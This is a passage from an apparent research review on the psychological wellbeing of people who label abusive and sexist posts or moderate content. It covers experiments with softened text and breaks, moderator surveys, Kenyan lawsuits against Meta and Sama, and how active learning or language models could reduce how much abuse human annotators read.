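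Hiding targets would make little sense in a sexism project, because an annotator who can't see whom a post is about can't tell whether it is aimed at women. Softening would not protect the annotator from the comment about delicate flowers, because it has no harsh words for the program to replace.

Softening the text could also change the finer labels. In EDOS, replacing a slur with a polite word would remove the evidence for the casual-slur type, and toning down an aggressive attack could turn it into a descriptive one. Participants in the *HateBuffer* experiment only had to keep or delete each comment, so their steady accuracy doesn't show that softened text would work for EDOS's 11 types. Even in this simpler task, some participants wanted to reverse decisions when they learned in interviews that a neutral word had replaced an ethnic or sexist slur.

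A button that reveals the original wording solves part of this problem. But half of the people interviewed from that group used it often, because they felt responsible for getting the decision right. One person avoided it and used it only twice. If conscientious annotators reveal nearly everything, the softened text does little to protect them. Annotators who avoid the button have less information when they choose a label.

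Preparing softened text also exposes people to the original. Park and colleagues started with a dataset in which annotators had already marked the targets and insults. The two lead authors reviewed 600 comments to choose 100, had a language model write ten versions of each, and picked three by hand. A project with unlabelled posts would need software to do all of this unaided, and would have to rely on it not to remove the words that make a post abusive. Softened text might be better suited to people who need only the gist, such as a manager checking the progress of a batch.

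### Pleasant pictures and videos in breaks

Experiments on breaks have mostly tested what people look at while resting. Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022), in *Awe Versus Aww*, recruited 387 crowdworkers, nearly all with moderation experience, to judge invented or edited social media posts for about 45 minutes. Everyone could take a 30-second break after every 20 posts. During breaks, one group saw only the words "Take a break!", another also saw baby animals, and the third saw beautiful landscapes. The methods section gives the total number of posts as 400, but the abstract gives it as 200.

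The pictures didn't reduce stress, fatigue or distress. Among people with two years' experience or less, the groups did not differ significantly in fatigue or distress. Among more experienced moderators, those who saw pictures felt worse than those who saw only the words:

| Experienced moderators, compared with a plain break | Fatigue | Emotional distress |
|---|---|---|
| Baby animals | 0.47 standard deviations higher | 0.64 higher |
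| Landscapes | 0.46 higher | 0.77 higher |

These differences are moderate to fairly large, but uncertain. A survey error prevented proper random assignment, so participants chose one of three links that differed only in their number. The researchers measured wellbeing only after the task, so they can't show that the groups started out equal. They had also predicted that pictures would help, so the finding of harm needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

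Cook and colleagues suggest that pictures of cute animals remind experienced moderators of the innocent people they are trying to protect, which makes the work feel endless, but they didn't measure this. Perhaps looking at a picture interferes with rest, although that wouldn't explain why only experienced moderators were worse off. Both explanations support leaving the screen blank during breaks and letting people decide what to do.

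The experiment doesn't show whether breaks help, because every group had them. Experienced moderators were more stressed after the task (2.54 against 2.30 on a scale of 1 to 5), but this doesn't show that long service causes stress. People with longer service may differ in other ways, and those who coped worst may already have quit.

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) reported a more hopeful result in *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks*. Seven groups of 40 crowdworkers watched ten short clips of car crashes without visible injuries. After each clip, participants answered three questions about the weather, the place and the number of cars. They rated ten negative emotions before and after the task.

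| Version | Negative emotions that rose significantly | Correct answers, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Original clips | 6 | 22.4 |
| Pleasant videos between clips | 1 | 21.1 |
| Clips turned into cartoons | 0 | 13.2 |
| Blurred clips | 5 | 18.0 |
| Grey clips | 6 | 21.1 |
| Text about the value of the work | 9 | 22.5 |
| Video about the value of the work | 6 | 22.9 |

Cartoons seem to have protected people best, but they also made it hard to see what was happening, and accuracy fell from 75% to 44%. Pleasant videos barely reduced accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that both methods reduce negative emotions.

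The statistics don't fully support this. The researchers compared each group's emotions before and after and counted those that rose significantly, but they didn't test whether one group's increase was smaller than another's. An emotion could rise just enough to be significant in one group and fall just short in another, and the two groups would look quite different in the table. The counts also use the ordinary 5% threshold, although the researchers had set a much stricter one to allow for testing so many emotions.

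The timing also favoured the pleasant videos. The last one came after the final crash and just before the questionnaire, so it may have lifted people's mood briefly without changing how they felt during the work. In a follow-up, nine people did the task on three consecutive days. Participants thought the videos and cartoons could help them keep going, but three weeks later nobody reported a significant change in daily life or emotions.

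Dropout may affect these comparisons too. *Exploring Intervention Techniques for Psychological Protection and Task Sustainability* (Lee, Seo and Song, 2025) reports accuracy figures for five groups that are identical to those in the table, so the data are apparently the same. In the blurred group, 30% dropped out, compared with 15% of those who saw the original clips and none of those who read the motivational text. People who found the clips upsetting may have been among those who left, in which case the final questionnaire would understate distress in the groups with more dropouts. That would fit with the text group, which had no dropouts, reporting the most negative emotions. In a separate survey in the same paper, 67% of 150 crowdworkers said they carry on when a task makes them feel bad, so finishing a task is weak evidence that a worker is all right.

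Cook's and Lee's results don't necessarily conflict. Cook's study used still pictures and text that attacked people, and most of its participants had been moderators. Lee's used videos and accidents that weren't shown to have harmed anyone, and its participants were ordinary crowdworkers. Labelling hateful posts is closer to the task in Cook's study, so annotation teams have little reason to expect pleasant videos to help.

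### Testing batch size, rotation and warnings

None of these experiments tested how batch size affected the way annotators felt, and none tested daily limits or rotation between abusive posts and other work. Park and colleagues mention a standard recommendation of a 7.5-minute break after 50 minutes, but it comes from a 1997 study of computer work in general. They call for research on how long and how frequent breaks should be for people who review hate speech.

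These studies also can't show whether content warnings help, because they had no unwarned group for comparison. Abercrombie and colleagues warned everyone three times before the task began, and Park and colleagues told all participants what to expect. Warning everyone was ethically right, and a fairer test would still do so but vary how much the warning says. One group might read that the task contains offensive content, while another learns roughly how many threats, slurs and insults to expect. Researchers could then compare how many people decline, how many drop out and how the rest feel.

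Batch size would be easier to test, because the experiment needn't expose anyone to extra abuse. Suppose each annotator has 800 posts to read in a fortnight. Half the annotators could read 80 a day for ten days and the other half 400 a day for two days, with the same mix of posts. Everyone would fill in a short questionnaire before starting, after each week and a month after finishing. Repeating a few posts would show whether the longer sessions also made labels less consistent.

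Most annotation teams are too small to run such an experiment alone. Detecting a difference of 0.35 standard deviations between two separate groups would require about 260 people in total. If every annotator tried both schedules, in random order, about 65 would probably be enough, assuming that a person's scores under the two schedules are moderately correlated. Four teams the size of the one that labelled EDOS could together provide that many people. They would have to leave a gap between the schedules, since distress from the first could carry over into the second.

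## What annotators and moderators say about their wellbeing

Most of the experiments on breaks and softened text lasted less than an hour, so they can't show how months of reading abuse affect people. One way to find out is to ask the workers. Researchers have surveyed content moderators more thoroughly than annotators, and some of the most troubling accounts come from former moderators who have gone to court.

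### One question after each task

DeepMind surveyed annotators while building Sparrow, an experimental chatbot. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes two tasks that could involve harmful language. In one, crowdworkers tried to provoke Sparrow into breaking a rule, such as the one against threatening statements. In the other, they read a finished conversation and judged whether Sparrow had broken a rule.

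In a survey after each task, annotators could rate how much the language had harmed their emotional or psychological wellbeing, compared with similar tasks without harmful language. They could answer "much more", "somewhat more", "about the same" or "less", or say they hadn't seen any harmful language. For the first job, annotators reported a worse effect than from similar tasks in 12 of 533 completed surveys (2.3%). For the second, 13 of 209 people (6.2%) reported a worse effect.

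The 6.2% is more relevant to labelling abusive posts because people in the second job read what others had written, as annotators do. People who tried to provoke Sparrow wrote half of each conversation themselves, and Sparrow's final version broke the rule only 8% of the time.

Even 6.2% may understate the effect of harmful language, because the total includes people who didn't see any. In pilots of the first job, 106 of 120 people said they had seen none. If the same share said so in the main study, only about 62 of the 533 surveys came from people who thought they had seen harmful language, and the 12 bad reports would be 19% of them.

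The question also asked for a comparison, so the answers can't show how people felt overall. Someone who found every task on the project miserable could truthfully answer "about the same". Because people answered straight after the task, the survey would also have missed any distress that built up over weeks.

Annotators could skip any task or rule to protect their wellbeing, without losing pay or standing. Those most upset by a topic may therefore have skipped it and never answered the survey about it, so the figures describe work in which people could avoid the worst material. Skipping didn't prevent all exposure, since people in the second job had to read a conversation before deciding to skip it. One annotator pointed out that just being asked to consider a topic could be upsetting.

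Glaese and colleagues were surprised by how low their figures were. They cite an earlier study by Welbl and colleagues, in which 62.3% of annotators said that labelling toxic text harmed their wellbeing more than labelling other text. Glaese and colleagues suggest that mixing harmful and harmless topics and letting people skip tasks may have helped, but they didn't test this. The two studies also used different tasks and annotators.

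The survey was still useful for running the project. The team started with strict limits on how often annotators could see each kind of harm, and raised a limit only if annotators didn't report that the harm was affecting them. Some annotators also said in a comment box that they felt bad about what they had written to provoke Sparrow, which the main question would have missed. The team then changed the instructions to say it understood that these messages might not reflect their real views.

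### Surveys of content moderators

Surveys of moderators use longer questionnaires that other researchers have already tested. One of these, the CORE-10, asks ten questions about the past week, covering anxiety, depression, trauma and risk of self-harm, and gives a score from 0 to 40. Spence and DeMarco used it to repeat their team's earlier survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*:

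| | Earlier survey | Spence and DeMarco |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 167 finished, of 213 who started | 160 of about 200 moderators at one company |
| How they heard about it | Social media, professional networks and colleagues | A link from company staff |
| Response rate | Unknown | 80% |
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Low wellbeing | 27.4% | 28.8% |

Neither survey included a comparison group, so the researchers relied on figures from other studies. About 17% of students in one British study had moderate to severe distress, and about 15% of people in community samples have low wellbeing. Moderators did worse on both measures, but the groups also differ in age and country, so the gaps can't be attributed to moderation alone.

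Recruitment could explain some of the difference between the two surveys. The first was open to any moderator who came across it, and people who were struggling may have been more likely to respond. Company staff sent out the link to the second, which could have made moderators more guarded even though their answers were anonymous. The first group was also mostly women, while the second was mostly men in Asia.

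The 80% response rate limits how wrong the second survey can be about that company. Thirty-nine of the 160 respondents had moderate to severe distress. If none of the 40 people who didn't answer were distressed, the rate for the whole workforce would be about 20%, and if all of them were, it would be about 40%. We can't calculate a similar range for the first survey because nobody knows how many moderators saw the invitation.

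In both surveys, moderators who saw distressing content every day were more distressed than those who saw it less often. In the second, these moderators scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, who scored about the same as people who saw it less often still. Daily exposure may well cause distress, but Spence and DeMarco asked moderators about content they found distressing, and someone who is already unhappy may find more content distressing.

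Working conditions seem to matter too. In the first survey, moderators reported less distress if they had supportive colleagues and heard how their work helped users, and more distress if they felt bad about taking breaks. Once the researchers accounted for these factors, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant. However, distress could be the cause rather than the result, because it can make colleagues seem less supportive and breaks harder to enjoy.

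Counselling is also less useful if people don't trust it. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, 31% of respondents had at least some concern about the confidentiality of the company's wellbeing services, and these respondents reported more distress than the others. People who used the services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but not significantly less distress overall.

### High scores and diagnoses

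A high score on a questionnaire is much more common than a diagnosis. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support and didn't expect to see distressing content. Everyone filled in questionnaires and had an interview with a trained clinical interviewer.

| | Moderators (19) | Labellers and support staff (26) |
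|---|---|---|
| Above the PTSD cut-off on a questionnaire | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | 5.3% | 0% |
| Above the depression cut-off on a questionnaire | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 15.8% | 0% |
| Past major depression, by interview | 57.9% | 26.9% |

Five moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off, but the interviewers diagnosed only one. On the depression measure, 42% of moderators scored above the cut-off, but so did nearly a third of the comparison group, who did no moderation. The moderators' 42% therefore can't all be attributed to distressing content.

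The paper reports that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but this figure is based on three cases among moderators and none in the comparison group. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

The large gap in PTSD severity from the interviews is also hard to interpret, because much of it comes from who qualified for a rating. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people they judged to have been through a qualifying trauma, which included all 19 moderators but only one of the 26 other workers. That worker scored 1 and the group average was 0.04, so the other 25 must have been counted as zero.

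Gauthier and colleagues didn't assess anyone before they started the job, so some of the past depression may have begun before then. They also surveyed 166 moderators working for contractors abroad, mainly in Asia and Latin America. Similar proportions scored above the cut-offs (25.9% for PTSD and 48.5% for depression), but this survey had no interviews or comparison group.

Cut-off scores on mental health questionnaires may not mean the same thing everywhere. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2025) examined 143 studies that had tested questionnaires in related occupations. It identified 12 measures that researchers could adapt for content reviewers, but found serious gaps in testing in the regions where much of this work takes place. It also distinguished questionnaires that help clinicians diagnose individuals from those designed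 for workplace research. A burnout questionnaire, for example, can show that one team is more exhausted than another, but not that anyone is ill.

### Telling crowdworkers what they will see

Crowdworkers usually have no company counsellor, so what they know before accepting a task matters more. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Worker Discretion Advised*, held separate one-hour design sessions with 15 people who create crowdsourced tasks, 11 crowdworkers and three platform employees. Participants discussed mock-ups of warnings and controls, from generic notices to detailed descriptions of the content.

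The task creators worried most that a frank warning would put people off. One data analyst expected most workers to switch on a filter for sensitive tasks, leaving too few participants. Some workers cared most about pay or whether a task was fun, and some didn't want a filter because it would leave them with less work. Others relied on the description to decide whether they could "stomach" a task, and one said they would accept fewer tasks to protect their mental health.

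A vague warning can fail even when everyone reads it, because people may interpret it differently. One task creator thought "sensitive" content meant private information about workers, while another gave cyberbullying as an example.

Workers don't always know their limits in advance. One realised only after a task showed them a violent fight that they never wanted to see people getting injured. Asking about preferences when someone joins a platform is therefore not enough, because workers also need to be able to change their minds and leave a task partway through.

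A platform executive suggested telling workers the odds of seeing a particular kind of harmful content, such as 1 in 100. Workers would also need to know how many posts they will read. At 1 in 100, someone who labels 57 posts, the average in EXIST 2023, has a 44% chance of seeing at least one example. An EDOS annotator who labels 3,160 posts should expect to see about 32.

The same executive proposed letting workers answer five extra harmless questions in place of a harmful one. This would give them a choice, but avoiding harm would take much more work, and the people who most need the money would have the strongest reason to accept the abusive content. A warning can help workers decide, but it can also make harm look like something they agreed to. A product manager at one of the platforms acknowledged that asking workers to opt in also gives the company "some cover".

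Qian and colleagues interviewed people only in the US and the UK, and recorded their views on possible designs. They didn't test whether detailed warnings reduce distress or measure how many workers such warnings put off. The task creators' fear of losing workers is plausible, but nobody in the study had evidence of how large the effect would be.

### Testimony and lawsuits

Surveys of current workers miss people who have left, including those who left because the job made them ill. Some of these people become known through lawsuits. Several of the best-known cases are in Kenya, where Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, used the outsourcing company Sama to moderate content.

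Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, brought the first case. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*, Motaung says he earned about $2.20 an hour reviewing posts that included beheadings and child abuse, and that the job adverts didn't warn applicants about such material. He also alleges human trafficking and poor mental health support. Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate". Meta declined to comment on the case, but has said it takes its responsibility to reviewers seriously.

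TechCabal's *Meta's ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* (2024) reports a separate case in which 187 former moderators say Sama and Meta dismissed them unfairly. They are seeking $1.6 billion, or about $8.6 million each, and allege that the companies cut their jobs in retaliation for a petition about working conditions. Meta argued that they couldn't sue it in Kenya because it isn't based there.

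In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts could not hear the two cases. It did not rule on whether the work had caused psychological harm. The two sides in the group case had tried mediation in 2023 but did not settle. In February 2026, the employment court postponed a further ruling, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says delayed progress towards a trial.

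News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health* reports that a psychiatrist, Ian Kanyanya, examined 140 of the claimants in the group case. He said many still showed signs of PTSD and major depression about a year after leaving the job. According to The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, at least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication to cope, and some said their marriages had broken down.

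These findings can't show how common such harm is among moderators, because people who are ill have more reason to join the lawsuit. If 140 out of 200 workers had symptoms, the job would look extremely dangerous, but if it were 140 out of 5,000, the risk would look much lower. The examinations do suggest that symptoms can last long after the job ends, which a survey of current employees can't show.

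In August, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) reported a newer suit, brought by 30 former moderators over work that included training Meta's AI on data captured through its Ray-Ban smart glasses. They say they had to watch violence, nudity and child sexual exploitation. One of them, identified only as "MAE", accuses Meta and Sama of intimidation and of dismissing people who didn't comply. These are allegations, and the rulings in the two older cases don't settle them.

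The dispute was ongoing in November 2026. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was calling for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. It argues that workers have to pursue a contractor while the company that benefits from their work keeps its distance. The same problem can arise in annotation if a research team buys labels from a vendor and never meets the people who read the posts.

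Spence and DeMarco cite a Spanish ruling that one moderator's mental health condition was work-related. The Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'* notes that Facebook settled with moderators in the United States in 2020. A settlement doesn't establish what caused anyone's illness.

The Kenyan work closest to annotating abusive posts was probably the outsourced labelling of toxic text for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that people who worked on ChatGPT joined moderators for Meta and TikTok in demanding that the companies face up to the harm the work does to people. Their demand is a reason not to assume that labelling text is harmless, but it doesn't show how many labellers were harmed.

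### How to monitor wellbeing during a project

A project can learn more from a few short surveys at the right times than from one long survey at the end. For a team like the one that labelled EDOS, the schedule could be:

| When | What annotators answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first post | A short distress questionnaire, such as the CORE-10 | Shows how people felt before the work |
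| After each two-week batch | The same questions, plus a comment box | Catches changes while the team can still respond |
| On leaving, at any point | The same questions, plus an optional reason for leaving | Shows whether distressed people are dropping out |
| One and six months after the work ends | The same questions | Catches symptoms that last or appear late |

Although the first survey is the easiest to leave out, later surveys can't easily replace it. If annotators resembled the British students in the earlier comparison, about three of the 19 would have had moderate to severe distress before reading any posts. A closing survey alone couldn't distinguish them from people the work had harmed.

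The questionnaire should also suit the kind of harm it is meant to detect. Park and colleagues' questions about mood and fatigue suit short-term effects, but they could miss the intrusive thoughts or lasting distrust that vicarious trauma can involve.

Full anonymity makes it easier to be honest, but it also stops anyone from helping. The CORE-10 covers risk to oneself, and a team can do very little about a worrying answer if it doesn't know who gave it. It is better for a counsellor outside the project to hold the names, contact anyone whose answers cause concern, and give the team only group results. In a very small team, even an average can reveal one person's answers, so the counsellor may need to combine several batches before reporting. The team can also provide an anonymous comment box for complaints about the project itself.

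At a minimum, the counsellor should also be able to pause a person's work without loss of pay, move them to milder posts and arrange further care. Referring people to local services may not be enough. Gonzalez and Matias cite a figure of 0.2 mental health professionals per 100,000 people in Kenya.

Given the reliability that Spence and DeMarco report, measurement error alone could make one person's CORE-10 score differ by up to about nine points between two surveys. The average for 19 people is steadier, with a margin of error of roughly 2.7 points if scores at the two times are strongly correlated. That is precise enough to detect a rise as large as the gap between daily and less frequent exposure, but not a small one. For individuals, a modest rise or a worrying comment should lead to a friendly conversation. Waiting for statistical certainty would mean ignoring people who need help, and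 an unnecessary conversation does little harm.

### Who answers and who leaves

Fear of losing work can make any of these surveys look too positive, as it may have done with the EDOS closing survey. Having an outside counsellor collect the answers reduces the problem. So does asking again after the final payment, although people who hope for another contract may still be cautious.

A project can look safer as it goes on if the people it distresses most drop out. The earlier moderator survey found no link between time in the job and distress, which could mean that moderators adapt or that the most distressed leave.

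In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) studied moderators at TaskUs, the outsourcing company where the researchers work. The moderators had access to the company's resilience training. The researchers first surveyed 311 people who had been in the job for up to three months, then followed them as their time in the job increased. All 311 answered a second time, but only 131 had a third result. The researchers don't know how many of the other 180 left the company, chose not to answer or hadn't worked there long enough for a third survey.

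| Average secondary traumatic stress (10 to 50) | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a result | 21.1 | 21.5 | 21.2 |
| The 131 with all three results | 20.2 | 20.4 | 21.2 |
| The other 180 (calculated) | 21.8 | 22.3 | None |

Stress rose by about one point among the 131 people with all three results. The overall average in the top row rose slightly and then fell back, but it fell only because the more stressed group was missing from the third survey. The differences are small and could be due to chance, but a larger gap of this kind could hide real harm.

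The paper found no significant rise in secondary traumatic stress, a small rise in burnout and a small fall in resilience. It can't show whether the training helped, because it had no similar group that went without the training. People also took the first survey after they had started moderating, on average about two months in. All 311 participants answered both surveys, so the data leave out anyone who quit before the second.

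TaskUs made participation voluntary, used researchers who didn't manage the moderators, and kept individual answers within the research team. These were sensible precautions, but the company was still evaluating its own programme with its own employees. An independent group would have less reason to hope for a good result, and moderators might trust it more.

### From graphic video to abusive text

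The moderator figures shouldn't be used as estimates for people who label sexist posts. About two-thirds of Gauthier and colleagues' international moderators had reviewed material of children being physically or sexually abused, and a similar share had reviewed terrorist content. Some of the reported symptoms are tied to that material. In *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2023), moderators who had seen child abuse said in interviews that children set off intrusive images and that they avoided being around children.

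Those international moderators also spent longer on potentially distressing material, averaging three hours a day, or about 130 hours over two months of five-day weeks. An EDOS annotator read roughly 1,100 abusive posts in two months, which would take six to 18 hours at 20 seconds to a minute each. The moderators' exposure was therefore about seven to 21 times as long, and much of what they saw was worse.

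PTSD may also be the wrong main outcome to measure in annotators. The standard definition covers people whose work repeatedly exposes them to disturbing details of traumatic events, including through a screen. A detailed account of a rape might count as such exposure, but most insults and stereotypes wouldn't. An annotator could become anxious, exhausted or more distrustful of men without meeting the definition, so a project that checked only for PTSD could miss these harms.

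Text can be harmful even without images. Gonzalez and Matias cite research linking work with hate speech to intrusive thoughts and constant alertness. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, 77% of moderators had seen hate speech, but the results don't separate its effects from those of other material. AlEmadi and Zaghouani's 2024 paper on the emotional effects of annotating hate speech is a literature review and adds no new measurements.

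The findings on working conditions probably apply more widely than the rates of illness. Annotators have as much reason as moderators to want supportive colleagues, breaks they don't feel guilty about and counselling they can trust. Crowdworkers who label abuse alone may have none of these, so the same posts could affect them more than they would people in a close team.

A direct test would follow two groups of annotators from before they label their first post until several months after they label their last. One group would label abusive text and the other harmless text, with the same pay, pace and support.

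## Can automated labelling reduce how much abuse people read?

Even without knowing exactly how harmful abusive posts are, a project can reduce the number that people read by training its classifier on fewer labels or letting a language model do some of the labelling. Both approaches reduce the workload, but the posts left for people tend to include a higher proportion of abuse, so exposure may fall much less.

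### Choosing which posts to label

Active learning, which Rahman and colleagues used to find hateful tweets at lower cost, works in a loop:

1. People label a small starter set, and the team trains a classifier on it.
2. The classifier scores the unlabelled posts and picks the ones it is least sure about.
3. People label those posts.
4. The team retrains the classifier on all the labels so far and returns to step 2.

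Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, simulated this with Wikipedia comments and tweets that people had already labelled. They hid the labels and revealed each one only when the classifier selected that post. Each pool had 20,000 posts, of which 5%, 10% or 50% were abusive. The classifier, a small language model called DistilRoBERTa, started with 20 labels and received 50 more in each round.

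It needed only 170 to 300 labels to reach 90% of the score it got from all 20,000. With up to 2,000 labels, it matched or beat the full-data score in four of the six pools and came within 0.002 in the other two. These results slightly overstate what a real team could expect, because the researchers used the best score from any round, and a real team wouldn't know which round that was.

The method reduces the number of abusive posts people read by less than it reduces the total. Over successive rounds, the classifier selected closer to an even mix of abusive and harmless posts. A pool with 5% abuse contains 1,000 abusive posts, so if half of the 2,000 selected posts were abusive, people would read all the abuse and be spared only harmless posts. If the team stopped at 300 labels, people would read about 150 abusive posts. On the Wikipedia pool with 5% abuse, 300 labels were already enough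 to beat the full-data score, so stopping early could spare annotators most of the abusive posts.

Labelling fewer comments may matter more than selecting them carefully. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, tested four selection methods on German TikTok comments, after a language model had filtered out those that weren't about immigration. None reliably beat random selection. Four classifiers trained on 530 human labels reached 96% to 97% of their scores with 3,800 labels when the comments selected were those they classified with the least confidence, and 93% to 97% when the comments were selected at random. Random selection also avoids the drift towards abusive posts.

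These savings apply to yes/no questions. EDOS has 91 backhanded compliments among its 20,000 posts, so a random 2,000 would include about nine, too few to train a classifier to recognise them. Also, the abuse in the Wikipedia comments and tweets was mostly explicit, which makes it easier to learn from a few examples.

### Learning from posts nobody has labelled

Another way to save labels is continued pre-training. A language model practises on unlabelled posts, typically by guessing hidden words, and so picks up a forum's slang before it sees any labels. This was the purpose of the two million unlabelled posts that came with EDOS. In the EDOS paper, Kirk and colleagues report F1 scores for two models with and without this practice:

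| | Sexist or not | Category | Finer type |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, labels only | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| DistilBERT, with unlabelled posts | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| DeBERTa, labels only | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| DeBERTa, with unlabelled posts | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

DeBERTa's score doubled on the finer types and rose by 0.11 on the categories, but on both tasks it had started below DistilBERT, a much smaller model. Its first training runs on those tasks may have gone badly, which would explain some of the gain. The other scores changed by about 0.02 or less.

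Continued pre-training on unlabelled posts reduces how much abuse annotators read only if the team then asks them to label fewer posts. Kirk and colleagues trained every model on the same 14,000 labelled posts, so their results don't show how many labels this pre-training could replace.

### Language models as annotators

A language model can also do the labelling itself. Hakimi and colleagues compared six German-speaking crowdworkers with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and an open model, Qwen3.5. Both the people and the models labelled whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed them negatively. The researchers then trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on comments that several people had labelled.

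Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were about as good as those trained on crowdworkers' labels for the same 3,800 comments. Three of the four classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels for nearly 25,000 comments were better than those trained on the human labels. The larger set of GPT-5.2 labels cost $28, while the 3,800 human labels cost $316.

However, the human labels were a fairly weak standard. Only one crowdworker read each of those 3,800 comments, and the budget for the main round allowed about ten seconds per reading. The result shows that a model can replace quick, single labels from a crowd, but not that it can replace a trained team backed by expert adjudication, like the one behind EDOS.

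People still had to label the test comments, which took 4,350 readings. Leaving the other 3,800 comments to GPT-5.2 would therefore have cut human reading by a little under half.

*Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) compares Anthropic's model Claude with two people who labelled parliamentary speeches for sexism. Claude's kappa with the final human labels was 0.49, while the two people's kappa with each other was 0.34. The higher kappa doesn't make Claude the better annotator, because the final labels came after the two people had resolved their disagreements, and an agreed label is easier to match than another person's first answer.

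### Clear posts and contested posts

Automated labels match human labels much better on posts that people agree on than on posts that divide them, which an average score doesn't show. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) describes a set of 10,753 tweets, each labelled by five people. Classifiers from 2021 had an F1 score of about 0.91 on tweets where all five agreed and 0.62 where they split three to two, and newer models showed the same trend.

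Recent language models have the same difficulty. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, yes/no tasks from 14 political science studies. The three authors labelled the same texts without discussing them. In the seven tasks where the authors agreed most, the models matched one author 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when they disagreed.

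On contested texts, where three people split two to one on a yes/no question, the models matched the majority 66% of the time, about as often as one of the three people would. GPT-5.6 Terra and the trained Arabic models had similar trouble with contested comments in MuDAS.

This is a poor basis for using a model as an adjudicator. The earlier calculation showed that expert review improves labels only if the expert is more accurate than a single annotator, and on contested posts these models performed like one more annotator. None of the 14 political tasks was about online abuse, and newer models may do better. But no model can reliably match a majority label that might have been different with three other annotators.

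*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* reports that models repeated their own labels consistently (a median kappa of 0.91) but agreed much less with the human majority (0.54). Getting the same answers from three runs of one prompt is therefore very little evidence that those answers are right. The share of tweets labelled hateful ranged from 14.5% to 53%, depending on the model and how researchers presented the task. When people labelled the same tweets in Kern and colleagues' five versions of the task, the share ranged from 27% to 34%.

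### Leaving the clear posts to a model

Since models do best on clear posts, a project could let one label those and give people the rest. Suppose a model labels 60% of 20,000 posts, and three people read each of the others. First-round readings fall from 60,000 to 24,000 (8,000 × 3). How much abuse people read depends on which 12,000 posts the model takes. These are the results for a dataset like EDOS, with 4,854 sexist posts:

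| The model labels | Readings by people | Readings of sexist posts | Share that are sexist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 14,562 | 24% |
| 12,000 posts with the usual mix | 24,000 | about 5,800 | 24% |
| 12,000 posts, including half of the sexist ones | 24,000 | about 7,300 | 30% |
| 12,000 posts, none of them sexist | 24,000 | 14,562 | 61% |

In the last row, the workload falls by 60%, but people read as much sexism as before, with far fewer harmless posts in between. To reduce exposure, a project has to let the model label plainly sexist posts as well as plainly harmless ones.

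How much each person reads also depends on staffing. If the 19 EDOS annotators shared 24,000 readings, each would read about 1,260 posts instead of 3,160. If the project hired only eight annotators because there was less to read, each would read 3,000. The experts' workload might not change, because if the model labelled only clear posts, the 3,700 to 4,400 that annotators disagreed about would all be among the 8,000 left for people.

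The arrangement also depends on the model identifying which posts are clear, and its stated confidence is an unreliable guide. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, found that language models were often overconfident about offensive posts that had divided annotators. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, models' confidence in labels for offensive language fell by an average of 6.6 percentage points when they were given six tweets at a time instead of one. If a team sent reviewers every post labelled with less than 90% confidence, the number of posts reviewers received would depend partly on how many the model was given at once.

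Training a classifier on a model's labels can make its errors harder for human reviewers to catch. When Hakimi and colleagues trained classifiers on GPT-5.2's labels, the classifiers were more than 90% confident in 11% to 30% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. If people reviewed only the posts on which a classifier was at most 90% confident, they would never see these errors.

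Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several models and sending people the texts on which the models disagree. In their study, the 13 models disagreed roughly three times as much on texts that divided the human coders. *What Majority Labels Hide* reports that variation in GPT-5.6 Terra's repeated answers was usually no better at finding contested comments than a simple program that checked which words appeared. Comparing different models may work better than repeating one, or comments about sexism may be harder to sort than political texts. A team could test either method by having people label a few hundred random posts before relying on it.

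### A model as an extra voter

*AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate speech datasets in African languages, uses another mixed design for some of its languages, counting a label from an earlier "pre-annotation" step as one vote alongside those of three annotators. If a model supplied that vote, the labels might improve, but three people would still read every post. Four votes can also split evenly, so the project would need a tie-breaking rule.

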